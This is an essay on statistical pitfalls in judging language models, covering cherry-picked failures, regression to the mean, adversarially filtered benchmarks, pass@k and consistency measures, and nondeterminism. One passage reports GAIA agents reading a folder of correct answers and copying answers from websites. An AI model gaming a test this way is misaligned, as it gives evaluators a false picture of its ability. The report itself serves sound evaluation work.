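Marcus later explained the small scale of the tests in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He and Davis had about 150 examples, thanks to "the kindness of strangers", and didn't feel comfortable asking for more. He accepted that this could give them a good hunch at most, and that any particular failure might not be solid. That is fair, and the company that refused them access bears some of the blame. But the caveat about particular failures also applies to the ones he and Davis used as illustrations in their article.

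### Six failures run again

Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, reran six prompts from these failures on a newer GPT-3. It answered four correctly and one questionably, which he scored as 4.5 out of six. In one prompt, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The 2020 model had suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw, and the newer one suggested removing the table's legs. Alexander also reran nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and counted between five and seven successes, depending on how strictly he graded. He argued that critics keep finding tasks that supposedly require real intelligence, and that a larger model of the same kind does those tasks a year or two later.

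Davis and Marcus replied that this method could detect only improvement, because a prompt that the 2020 model had failed can't come out worse. They therefore reran 80 prompts, including the earlier successes, and published the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. The 2022 model had 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, so the share of successes had risen only from 45% to 50%. It also failed some prompts that the 2020 model had got right. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave, and then three more join. The 2020 model had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Marcus suggested that Alexander's better result "may have been a fluke".

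Some improvement was to be expected even if the model had not changed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems. It will fail about 50 of them in the first round. If a tester reruns only those failures, the model will solve about 25 of them. Rerunning only the successes would instead produce about 25 failures, which the tester could report as a decline. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results chosen for being bad tend to be better the next time because they were partly due to bad luck.

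The size of the effect depends on how much luck affected the first round. If the model instead solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, it still fails about 50 in the first round. But it nearly always fails most of these, so it solves only about nine of them when the tester reruns them. If the model fails exactly the same problems every time, it solves none of them on the rerun.

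If the success rate had stayed at one half, at least four of six reruns would succeed 34% of the time, so Alexander's result could easily have been luck. But one half is probably too high for the 2020 model. In that year's tests, only about a third of the failed runs had a success at the other setting. At a rate of one third, the chance of four or more successes in six drops to 10%. It is lower still if temperature matters, because five of Alexander's six failures came from runs at a temperature of 0, and when GPT-3 failed at that setting, it succeeded at the higher temperature in only 4 of 26 cases. So the six reruns were some evidence of a real improvement, but Alexander's score exaggerated it.

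Two of the six prompts had already worked in 2020. Marcus and Davis list a sensible answer to the table problem at the higher temperature, and another at the lower temperature to a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. When they reran the six prompts in 2022, they got three right answers, one flawed and two wrong, slightly worse than Alexander's result.

Their comparison of 45% with 50% is also uneven, because the 2020 figure combines two temperatures while the 2022 runs all used 0.7. At 0.7, the 2020 model succeeded only 31% of the time, which makes the newer model's 50% a gain of 19 points rather than five. Other settings also differed, so this comparison isn't exact either, but it suggests that Davis and Marcus understated the improvement. They did notice that the newer model was less variable and gave fewer bizarre answers.

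### A bet that both sides expected to win

Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander turned it down because he also expected them to find many, as he explained in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022).

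The bet would have settled nothing, because a day is long enough to try hundreds of prompts, and both a fairly good reasoner and a poor one would fail some of them. Marcus came close to a better bet when he wrote that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt" in GPT-4 than in GPT-3. He and Alexander could have agreed on a fixed number of new prompts and a way to grade them, and then each predicted the failure rate.

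Alexander instead published his own predictions, including a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested beating a ten-year-old child as an example of that standard. This prediction is at least about how often a model fails, although it leaves open who would choose the problems.

In 2023, a LessWrong post, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's essay correctly. The test again used only prompts that earlier models had failed, but luck is very unlikely to explain a perfect score. By Alexander's stricter count, the newer GPT-3 had scored 9.5 out of 15, and a model with that success rate would get all 15 right about once in a thousand attempts.

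By then the prompts had been on the internet for years, so there was more reason to worry that GPT-4 had seen them in training. One commenter on the post suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on them. Another pointed out that the well-known articles quoted the wrong answers, which wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones. A third had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is a better check than either argument, though a very small one.

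The post also challenged Marcus to write new prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish, most of which would do the same to GPT-5. This is much harder than finding failures in an existing model. Nobody can search GPT-5 for failures before it exists, so a critic who succeeds has predicted something about what such models can't do.

### Searching for successes

The same arithmetic applies when someone searches for a right answer. A participant in the 2020 thread needed about twenty tries to get GPT-3 to count eight cookies. A model with a 5% success rate would get at least one right answer in twenty tries 64% of the time, and a model with a 50% success rate would almost always get one. At least one right answer in twenty tries therefore favours the 50% rate by only about 1.6 to 1, whereas a right answer on a single try would have favoured it by 10 to 1.

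The participant did say how many tries it took, which makes the result evidence against GPT-3. If the first right answer really came on the 20th try, that result is roughly 20,000 times more likely at the 5% rate than at the 50% rate. The answer was also strange, since GPT-3 wrote that there were four cookies and so the answer was eight.

People often search for successes by changing the wording. Alexander reran a prompt about keys somebody had left in a pub, and the newer GPT-3's completion put them in a purse. He thought the wording was partly responsible, so he rephrased the prompt to say that someone leaves their keys on a table in a bar and goes home. This time the completion was that the keys would be gone the next morning. He then asked a plain question and got the right answer, that the keys were on the table. The plain question may well have been clearer, but a model with a 50% chance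 of being right under any wording would also get at least one of three attempts right 87.5% of the time. Alexander printed all three attempts, so his readers can take the number of tries into account.

Another participant in the 2020 thread handled this well by posting the complete transcript after trying Marcus's old GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3. The participant mentioned rerunning one answer because the program had frozen, and left in a mistake on a question the participant had added, where GPT-3 counted eight cookies on three plates that held one each. Readers can therefore treat the answers as nearly unselected.

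Even when one success is enough, as with a computer-checked proof, nobody can tell how often the model would succeed without knowing how many attempts failed.

### Failures on social media

On social media, thousands of people search for failures, and nobody counts the attempts. Suppose a million people each ask a model one question, and it gives an absurd answer once in 10,000 times. That makes about 100 absurd answers. If the ten funniest spread widely, most people will see ten failures and no successes. A model that failed a tenth as often would still give about ten absurd answers, so people's feeds might look the same.

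Marcus thought other people's discoveries supported his conclusions about GPT-3. One example was a Facebook post in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed to a conversation published by the company Nabla. In it, GPT-3 told a user who asked about suicide to go ahead. Marcus saw this as a replication of his and Davis's worries about medical advice.

Independent discoveries of failures add some evidence, but less than they seem to. If many people search, many will find failures, even in a good model. It would mean more if they kept finding the same narrow failure. Marcus and Davis's categories, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and non sequiturs, are so broad that almost any mistake fits one of them.

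A shared failure can become more informative if other people try the same question. Their runs are fresh, so if nearly everyone gets the same wrong answer, the first one wasn't bad luck. But people who get a right answer have little reason to post it, and a company may fix a well-known failure within days. A few reruns by someone who promises to report them all are therefore more useful than many reruns by volunteers.

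### Test sets made from failures

When most models score above 90% on a test, it no longer separates them, so researchers collect harder questions that models get wrong, which can. But a score on such a set depends on which models the researchers used to choose the questions.

Alexander asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to the GPT models. The child got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. Marcus had published those questions because earlier GPT models failed them, and nobody had looked for questions that five-year-olds fail. The comparison is therefore biased against GPT-3, and it also includes only one child.

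Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect on larger test sets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 language models of the time and four existing question sets. In one set, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To find the hard questions for a given model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions. They removed the questions that most of these classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few questions qualified for removal.

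Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After Phang and colleagues filtered the set with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. When they filtered the questions with the model they were testing, that model usually fell several places and never rose.

Stronger filtering also left a larger share of questions on which the original labellers had disagreed. Five people had labelled each question, and it entered the set if at least three of them agreed. Some of the disputed questions may have been difficult, but others may have been ambiguous or had the wrong official answer. Anyone who searches for a model's failures will tend to collect flawed questions too, because a model can be marked wrong on a flawed question without making a mistake.

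In another method, people write new questions until they fool a particular model. For the second and third rounds of one such set, ANLI, the writers tried to fool a model called RoBERTa-large. When Phang and colleagues tested a newly trained copy of that model on those questions, it scored markedly below chance, while most of the other models scored at about chance. The low score was to be expected, because the writers had looked for questions that RoBERTa-large got wrong, so it doesn't show that the model was worse at the task than guessing.

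Builders now often let a panel of models vote on each question. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows how this disadvantages the panel's own members. Suppose four models answer every question, and the builder keeps a question only if fewer than two of them get it right. When exactly one of the other three gets a question right, a wrong answer from the fourth model keeps the question and a correct answer removes it. As long as the builder scores the same answers used in the vote, a model's own vote can lower its score on the final set but never raise it.

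Li measured the size of this effect using stored answers from many models. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a model lost an average of 4.07 percentage points because of its own vote when the panel had 8 members, and 0.39 points when it had 96. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the average loss was 6.48 points with 8 members and 1.03 with 64.

Li then scored the panel members on a second set of answers to the programming tasks, given in a different prompt format and not used in the vote. Only 31% to 34% of the penalty remained, so about a third of it seems to come from tasks that a model tends to do poorly on in either format. The rest was specific to the answers used in the vote, and part of it is probably regression to the mean. The experiment doesn't isolate that part, because the prompt format changed too.

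Selecting questions that some models fail can also put related models at a disadvantage. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, leaves out the MMLU questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight belonged to the Llama-2 line. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order on the remaining MMLU questions was reliably the reverse of their order on all the questions. In every pair, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. Human reviewers had also removed some questions, so Li can't attribute the result to the panel alone.

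Such sets are still useful for finding what models get wrong. But a score of 40% on questions chosen because models failed them doesn't mean a model solves 40% of the problems in the family, so it can't be compared with a 60% threshold that a tester chose for ordinary problems.

### When the search doesn't matter

One failure is enough to refute a claim that there are none. If a company says that its model never makes a mistake in three-step arithmetic, a critic can refute this by trying a million problems and publishing the one it gets wrong. One failure also matters when nobody would accept the behaviour even once. GPT-3's answer about suicide was good evidence that it was unsafe as a medical adviser, however many harmless conversations there had been.

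A failure can also be strong evidence against a claim of very high reliability, if the critic reports the number of tries. If a model fails at most one problem in 10,000, a critic who tries 100 random problems has at most a 1% chance of finding a failure. Finding a failure in 100 tries would be almost no evidence against a claim that the model succeeds 95% of the time, because a model with that success rate would nearly always fail at least once.

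For claims about ability, the failure has to recur. Marcus reported that Davis got GPT-3 to fail on his first try despite a popular prompt, "Let's think step by step". Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, reasoning that a new cow would take that long to be born. A failure on the first try deserves more weight than one found after a long search, but Davis and Marcus had used the example before, so the question wasn't picked at random. The failure shows that the prompt didn't prevent a known kind of mistake, but not how often the prompt helps.

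In a better example from the 2020 list, four prompts put an astronaut on the Moon during an eclipse and had GPT-3 continue with what she saw looking towards the Earth. The prompts varied the type of eclipse and the side of the Moon she was on. GPT-3 failed all four at both temperatures, and the newer version also failed all four in 2022.

These prompts stand out from a list of about 80, so the eight failures from 2020 were themselves found by searching. The four from 2022 are a fresher test. A model with the 50% success rate that Davis and Marcus measured that year would fail four ordinary prompts in a row about 6% of the time. Together, the results are fairly good evidence that these versions of GPT-3 couldn't work out what an eclipse looks like from the Moon. To confirm this, a tester could have written twenty new scenes, perhaps with an observer on Mars or a space station, and run each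 several times. Researchers later did much the same with the Alice problem, a puzzle about how many sisters a girl's brother has.

### Reporting the whole search

The simplest fix is to log every attempt, including those that seemed too dull to publish, with the exact prompt, model version, settings, answer and grade. The log should also include attempts made while writing the questions, since those are the ones Marcus and Davis lost. Near-duplicates should count as one problem, so that leaving out a word doesn't make one failure count as four.

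A small experiment by Davis (2022) comes close to this. A LessWrong user had reported that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and predicted that it would call some meaningful but odd questions nonsense. It did so with three, including one asking whether there are Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered seven questions, five of them correctly.

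Davis stated that these were all the examples he had run with that prompt, and concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but wasn't reliable. Because he reported the successes, readers can see some support for both parts of his conclusion. The log is still incomplete, since he also ran some of the questions with the user's original prompt and only summarised those results.

Testers should also fix a stopping rule before they begin. A critic who keeps going until the model fails will always finish with a failure, and the failure rate they report can mislead even if they count every problem they tried. If the true failure rate is 2%, and many critics each stop at their first failure and divide one by the number of problems they tried, their results will average about 8%, because those who happen to hit a failure early report very high rates. A tester who decides to run 200 problems, and runs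 all 200, avoids this. An optimist also needs a stopping rule, to avoid rewording a question until the answer is right.

A critic can still search freely for interesting failures first. If the search suggests a kind of problem the model can't do, the critic can then check this in a second test, with new problems and a fixed number of runs. Only the results of the second test should go into the estimate of the success rate.

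To find out whether a newer model has improved, a tester should run both models under the same settings on the old failures and on a random sample of all the old problems. Suppose the old model solves each problem 50% of the time and the new one 60%. On problems the old model failed once, the new model will get about 60% right, which looks like a rise from zero. But the old model will get about 50% of them right on its second attempt, so the real gain is ten percentage points. If the company has withdrawn the old model, the tester can't rerun it and has to rely on the random sample, which requires the old model's original results for every problem in the sample, including unpublished results.

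## Running the same problem many times

A tester who runs each problem once gets an average success rate, but very different models can have the same average. Suppose model S solves each problem in a family 80% of the time, while model T always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one run on each of many problems, both will score about 80%. The tester can tell them apart only by running the same problems repeatedly.

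People call both kinds of model inconsistent, but only model S gives different results when it is run on the same problem again. It behaves like a reasoner that sometimes makes mistakes. Model T solves the same four fifths of the problems every time. It may have memorised them, or it may have a sound method that doesn't cover the others.

### Three scores for repeated runs

Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k runs, became a popular measure of programming ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a model that OpenAI trained to write programs, and a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Someone who has such tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes, so it makes sense to measure whether any of the 100 works. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems in one try and 72.3% within 100 tries. On one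 problem its success rate was 0.5% per run, which gives a 39% chance of at least one correct program in 100 runs.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k requires the true success rate p, which a tester doesn't know. Putting the observed share of right answers in its place gives a biased result. The Codex paper instead has the tester run each problem n times, where n is at least k, and count the number of right answers, c. The estimate for that problem is

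1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If two of ten runs are right and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five runs, and 56 of them miss both right answers. The estimate is therefore 78%. The simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 67%, and on average it comes out too low. The tester then averages the estimates over all problems.

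*τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, because a customer-service agent doesn't get 100 tries at a request and a shop needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. In the benchmark, an agent (a model that can use tools) talks to a customer played by another model and changes a shop's or airline's database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run is correct. The simple formula, p^k, is too high on average. With ten runs per problem, it would give model S an average pass^5 of 0.41, when the true value is 0.33.

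GPT-4o solved more than 60% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight tries, was under 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving each task on each try, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. If it had always solved the same 61% of tasks and never the others, its pass^8 would have been 61%. GPT-4o was apparently between these extremes. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, which ran at a temperature of 1 while the agent ran at 0, so the conversations differed.

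Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed scoring outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all problems, where p is the fraction of runs in which the model solves a given problem. A problem scores 1 if the model always or never solves it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time.

| Measure | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
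| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Which model looks better depends on the measure. S is nearly perfect on pass@5, while T is well ahead on the other two measures. If T has memorised the four fifths of problems it solves, and S works out every answer but sometimes slips, the consistency score ranks memorisation above reasoning. The score also can't distinguish success from failure. A model that solves each problem 20% of the time gets 0.36, the same as S, and one that never solves anything gets 1.

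Rabanser and colleagues designed a useful score for people who deploy agents. Their example is an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts. They point out that an agent with 60% accuracy and high consistency succeeds on a fixed set of tasks, which they call "far more manageable" than unpredictable success. A company can find out which tasks such an agent fails and give those to people. But running the same problems more times can't show why a model succeeds on the others, which someone would need to know to judge whether it reasons.

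Repeated runs show whether a model's errors are occasional. If a tester takes the majority answer from five runs, S gets 94% of the problems right, because it seldom gets the same problem wrong in three or more runs, while T stays at 80%.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each. The GAIA tasks require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps.

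Five runs are too few to measure consistency without a correction. A problem scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Model S gets all five runs right by luck on 33% of problems, which makes it look perfectly consistent on them. Its expected score is 0.488, although its true score is 0.36. With n runs, the expected score is too high by (1 − true score)/n. A tester can correct this by multiplying the measured score by n, subtracting 1 and dividing by n − 1. For S, this gives (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4 = 0.36.

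The same researchers publish their results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they explain that they don't apply such a correction because the score is meant to describe the observed runs. An earlier version of the formula had a more serious fault, which gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The researchers fixed it after four readers noticed the mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low across all models, so agents that can solve a task often fail to do so reliably. Scores on the tracker's leaderboard range from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.87 means roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results over five runs, and a score of 0.55 means 47% to 70% did. The agent that scored 0.87 had 79% accuracy. If it had a 79% chance of solving each task on every run, its expected score would have been about 0.47. Its failures were therefore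 mostly concentrated on particular tasks, which makes it much more like T than S.

The study also found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Repeated failure on the same tasks probably also explains some of the smaller models' consistency. On the leaderboard, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has a consistency of 0.80, while one with 66.5% accuracy has 0.69. On Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that small model has an accuracy of 20.5% on the airline tasks and a consistency of 0.76. An agent with a 20.5% chance of solving each task would be expected to score 0.48 for consistency over five runs. The researchers acknowledge the effect of repeated failure when discussing GAIA's difficulty levels, where some models are more consistent on harder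 tasks, probably because they keep failing them.

Faulty tests can also produce consistency. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. If the official answer to a task is wrong, an agent that always does the right thing fails every time. In GAIA, agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that hosted the answers. An agent that looks up the answer may be consistent without reasoning about the task. The researchers closed these loopholes before producing their final results.

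### Right answers that were guesses

On multiple-choice problems, a model's accuracy includes lucky guesses. In a study from September 2026, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimates how many. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the problems and guesses blindly on the rest. If a is its accuracy and c the chance rate, then

a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

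If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, and gets 70% right on four-option problems, then it knows the answers to (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%, of them. It gets a quarter of the other 40% right by guessing, which adds ten percentage points, so one in seven of its right answers is luck.

The correction matters most when accuracy is low. Google's Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. By this estimate, its known share was 18%, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. A threshold of 60% accuracy on four-option problems corresponds to a known share of 47%.

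The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers, and on the rest it rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two. It also gets 70% right, but three in seven of its right answers are now luck. Althoubi notes that with partial knowledge, the model knows a smaller share of the answers than the formula suggests. The error can go the other way if a tempting wrong option makes the model do worse than chance when it doesn't know.

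### When pass@k reaches 100%

Guessing also inflates pass@k on problems with open answers if the tester allows enough tries. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random is right 0.1% of the time. In 1,024 tries, its chance of getting the right answer at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%.

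This affects a dispute about how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The trained model usually does better than the original on a single try, but the original often solves more problems when both get very many tries. Some researchers have concluded that the original could already reason about a wider range of problems.

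Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that drawing this conclusion can mean mistaking luck for reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems before and after such training. Before that training, the model reached a pass@k of 100% within 8,192 tries, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among those 30 would reach 99% within 136 tries.

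They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. Model S has a Cover@0.6 of 100% and a Cover@0.95 of zero, while T has 80% at both thresholds. If being able to reason about a problem requires a success rate of at least 60%, and reasoning consistently requires at least 95%, then S can reason about every problem but isn't consistent on any. T does both on 80% of the problems and neither on the rest.

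Dragoi and colleagues also show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and the result is the average success rate. For k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.5%, so pass@k measures little more than whether the model ever succeeds.

The threshold can change which training method looks best. On a set of integration problems, a model trained with a common method called GRPO had the highest average success rate, 59.7%, compared with 58.6% for a model trained with a variant called KL-Cov. The GRPO model also solved more of the problems at least 20% of the time, 66% compared with 62%. But the KL-Cov model solved 56% of the problems at least 80% of the time, while the GRPO model solved 49% that often.

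A tester needs many runs per problem to use Cover@τ at high thresholds. With five runs, model S would seem to meet the 95% standard on a third of the problems, because it gets all five right that often. With 50 runs, it would seem to do so on about one in a thousand.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that training makes a model lose rare correct solutions that would have been useful to people who can check answers automatically. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a training batch of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Training then has nothing to reinforce on that problem, while changes it makes for other problems can push the model further towards its usual wrong answer.

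Both arguments can be right, depending on how likely a guess is to succeed. Zhou's rare but recoverable problems are those the original model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. A program guessing blindly among 400 possible answers would succeed 0.25% of the time, which is within that range. A success rate of 1% means little if there are 100 plausible answers, but a lot if the answer is a long program that passes thorough tests. Other researchers keep pass@k but count a run as a success only if both its answer is correct and its working is sound.

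### Whether the wrong answers repeat

If a model can reason but sometimes slips, its wrong answers should vary from run to run. Althoubi measured this with the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. For example, if a model gives four wrong answers, three of them 12 and one 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability for that problem is 0.5.

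The main comparison used two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that can answer either with or without writing out their reasoning first. Both settings use the same trained network, so differences in training can't explain the results. Althoubi also tested four other models to see whether the pattern was more general. Counting each Qwen setting separately, this made eight configurations. Each answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 answers, 37,472 of them from the Qwen models.

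Wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the larger model's match rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49. On GPQA-Diamond, the smaller model's match rate rose from 0.65 to 0.77. It would have been 0.33 if the model's errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

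Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so their remaining errors were on a smaller and probably harder set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on the problems that each model got wrong at least twice in both settings. The figure still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, typically by about 0.12. Some comparisons were small, with only 21 shared problems for the smaller model on MATH-500, and the margin of error included zero in six of the nine. The evidence comes mainly from the agreement between the comparisons, all of which involve two models from the same family.

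Wrong answer keys could explain part of the pattern. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that finds the true answer every time will appear to repeat the same mistake. On such problems, a model that reasons better would be marked wrong in more runs, with the same answer each time. A tester can check for this by reading the problems on which the same answer is marked wrong in nearly every run.

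Even so, the result counts against the view that these models' remaining errors are mostly slips. Occasional slips can happen anywhere in the working, so they should lead to various wrong answers. A repeated wrong answer suggests that the model is misreading the problem, or using a faulty method or a shortcut that leads to the same error each time. But some slips, such as forgetting to carry a one, may also tend to produce the same wrong answer, so repetition doesn't prove that the model lacks a sound method.

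Althoubi's results for majority voting also suggest that errors are concentrated on particular problems. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 94.8% of MATH-500 right on a single run. If it had a 94.8% chance of solving each problem on every run, the most common of eight answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The actual figure was 96.4%, so voting removed less than a third of the errors. The rest were on problems where a wrong answer usually won the vote.

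Reasoning made errors more repetitive, but it also reduced the share of problems that the Qwen models got right in fewer than half of their runs, from an average of 37% to 14%. Voting therefore removed about the same fraction of errors on MATH-500, roughly a quarter, in models that reasoned and models that didn't.

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026), a smaller test, shows a similar concentration. It gave eight models 100 short trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking answered correctly 80.3% of the time and got 74% of the questions right in every run. The paper reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. If Opus had been 80.3% likely to answer each question correctly, it would have got only 52% right in all three runs, or 11% in all ten. Tang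 describes the gap between 80.3% and 74% as a sign of "stochastic reasoning", but it is small compared with the gap that model S would show. GPT-4o Mini was more erratic relative to its accuracy, answering correctly 39.7% of the time and getting 24% of the questions right in every run.

Five right answers in five runs can also come from a single lucky guess. Five independent guesses on a four-option question would all be right only about once in 1,000 attempts. But a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the same option every time, and if its choice is unrelated to the answer, it will be right on about a quarter of such questions. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions. Testers who use multiple-choice questions should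 shuffle the options between runs.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, but on commercial services it often doesn't, usually because of rounding.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. A language model adds a huge number of values for each token, and although it keeps more digits, the same kind of rounding error occurs.

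In September 2025, researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation between runs to the number of other people using the service (Willison, 2025). A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. People had previously blamed the variation on parallel processing, in which many parts of a chip work at once and may finish in a different order each time. The researchers found that the operations that would cause variation this way are usually absent when a model computes its next token.

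*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a user can get different results from the same request even if the computation gives identical results for identical batches, because the request lands in a different batch each time. The order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), this changes the last digits of the probabilities, which can change the chosen token when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Everything the model writes afterwards may then differ.

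The longer the model's working, the more chances there are for a token to flip between runs. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to flip, an answer of 7,000 tokens would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one flip. Using software that always adds numbers in the same order helps, and Thinking Machines Lab has published an example. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because no random draw is involved.

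Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that any remaining variation would come from sources other than sampling. They couldn't do this for reasoning models, which don't let users change the temperature. They also warn that their results may overestimate consistency for agents that need a higher temperature to perform best. Their agents' environments varied too, since web pages can change between runs.

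Zero temperature is therefore a poor setting for estimating how often a model makes mistakes. Five runs that follow nearly the same path are closer to one observation than to five, and any differences between them depend partly on how busy the server was. A tester should use the temperature at which people will use the model, and report it.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran safety prompts 100 times each and counted harmful or otherwise unacceptable answers. Temperature made only a modest difference, with a failure rate of about 5.5% at a temperature of 0 and 7.6% at 1. These are averages over many prompts, so the failures at 0 could come largely from a few prompts that nearly always fail.

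### How much a clean record proves

A model that solves a problem in every run could still have a failure rate above zero, but the more runs it completes, the lower that rate plausibly is. If the failure rate is f and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − f)^n. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

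Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to 5% for large n. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the approximation is poor for small n. After five runs without a failure, the exact limit is 45%, so the success rate could be as low as 55%. To show that a success rate is above 95%, a tester needs 59 runs without a failure.

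The limit applies only to what the tester sampled. If all 300 runs are on one problem, the result doesn't show how often the model fails on other problems. If the tester draws 300 problems at random from a family and runs each once, the limit applies to the average failure rate across the family.

Running 60 problems five times each gives 300 runs, but not 300 independent observations of the problem family. Suppose a model always fails 2% of the problems in the family and always solves the rest. A random sample of 60 problems has a 30% chance of including none that the model fails, in which case it will make no errors however many times the sample is repeated. With 300 different problems, that chance falls to about 0.2%. New problems are therefore more useful than repeated runs for estimating how often a model fails across a family. Repeated runs help determine whether it fails the same problems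 each time.

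## Rewording and altering the problem

A model that remembers an answer can give it correctly in every run. A tester can check whether the model has a method by changing the problem without changing the method needed to solve it. Suppose a baker makes 24 rolls, sells 9 in the morning and 7 in the afternoon, and the question is how many are left. The method is to subtract both sales from the total, which gives 8. The same method works if the wording or the numbers change, or if the problem mentions that three of the rolls had poppy seeds. Apart from occasional slips, a model that uses this method should do about equally well on all these versions.

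### What each kind of change tests

| Change | Example | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | After selling 9 rolls before noon and 7 later, how many of her 24 rolls does a baker still have? | The model depends on the phrasing of a problem it has seen | It may recognise the problem and recall the answer, which is still 8 |
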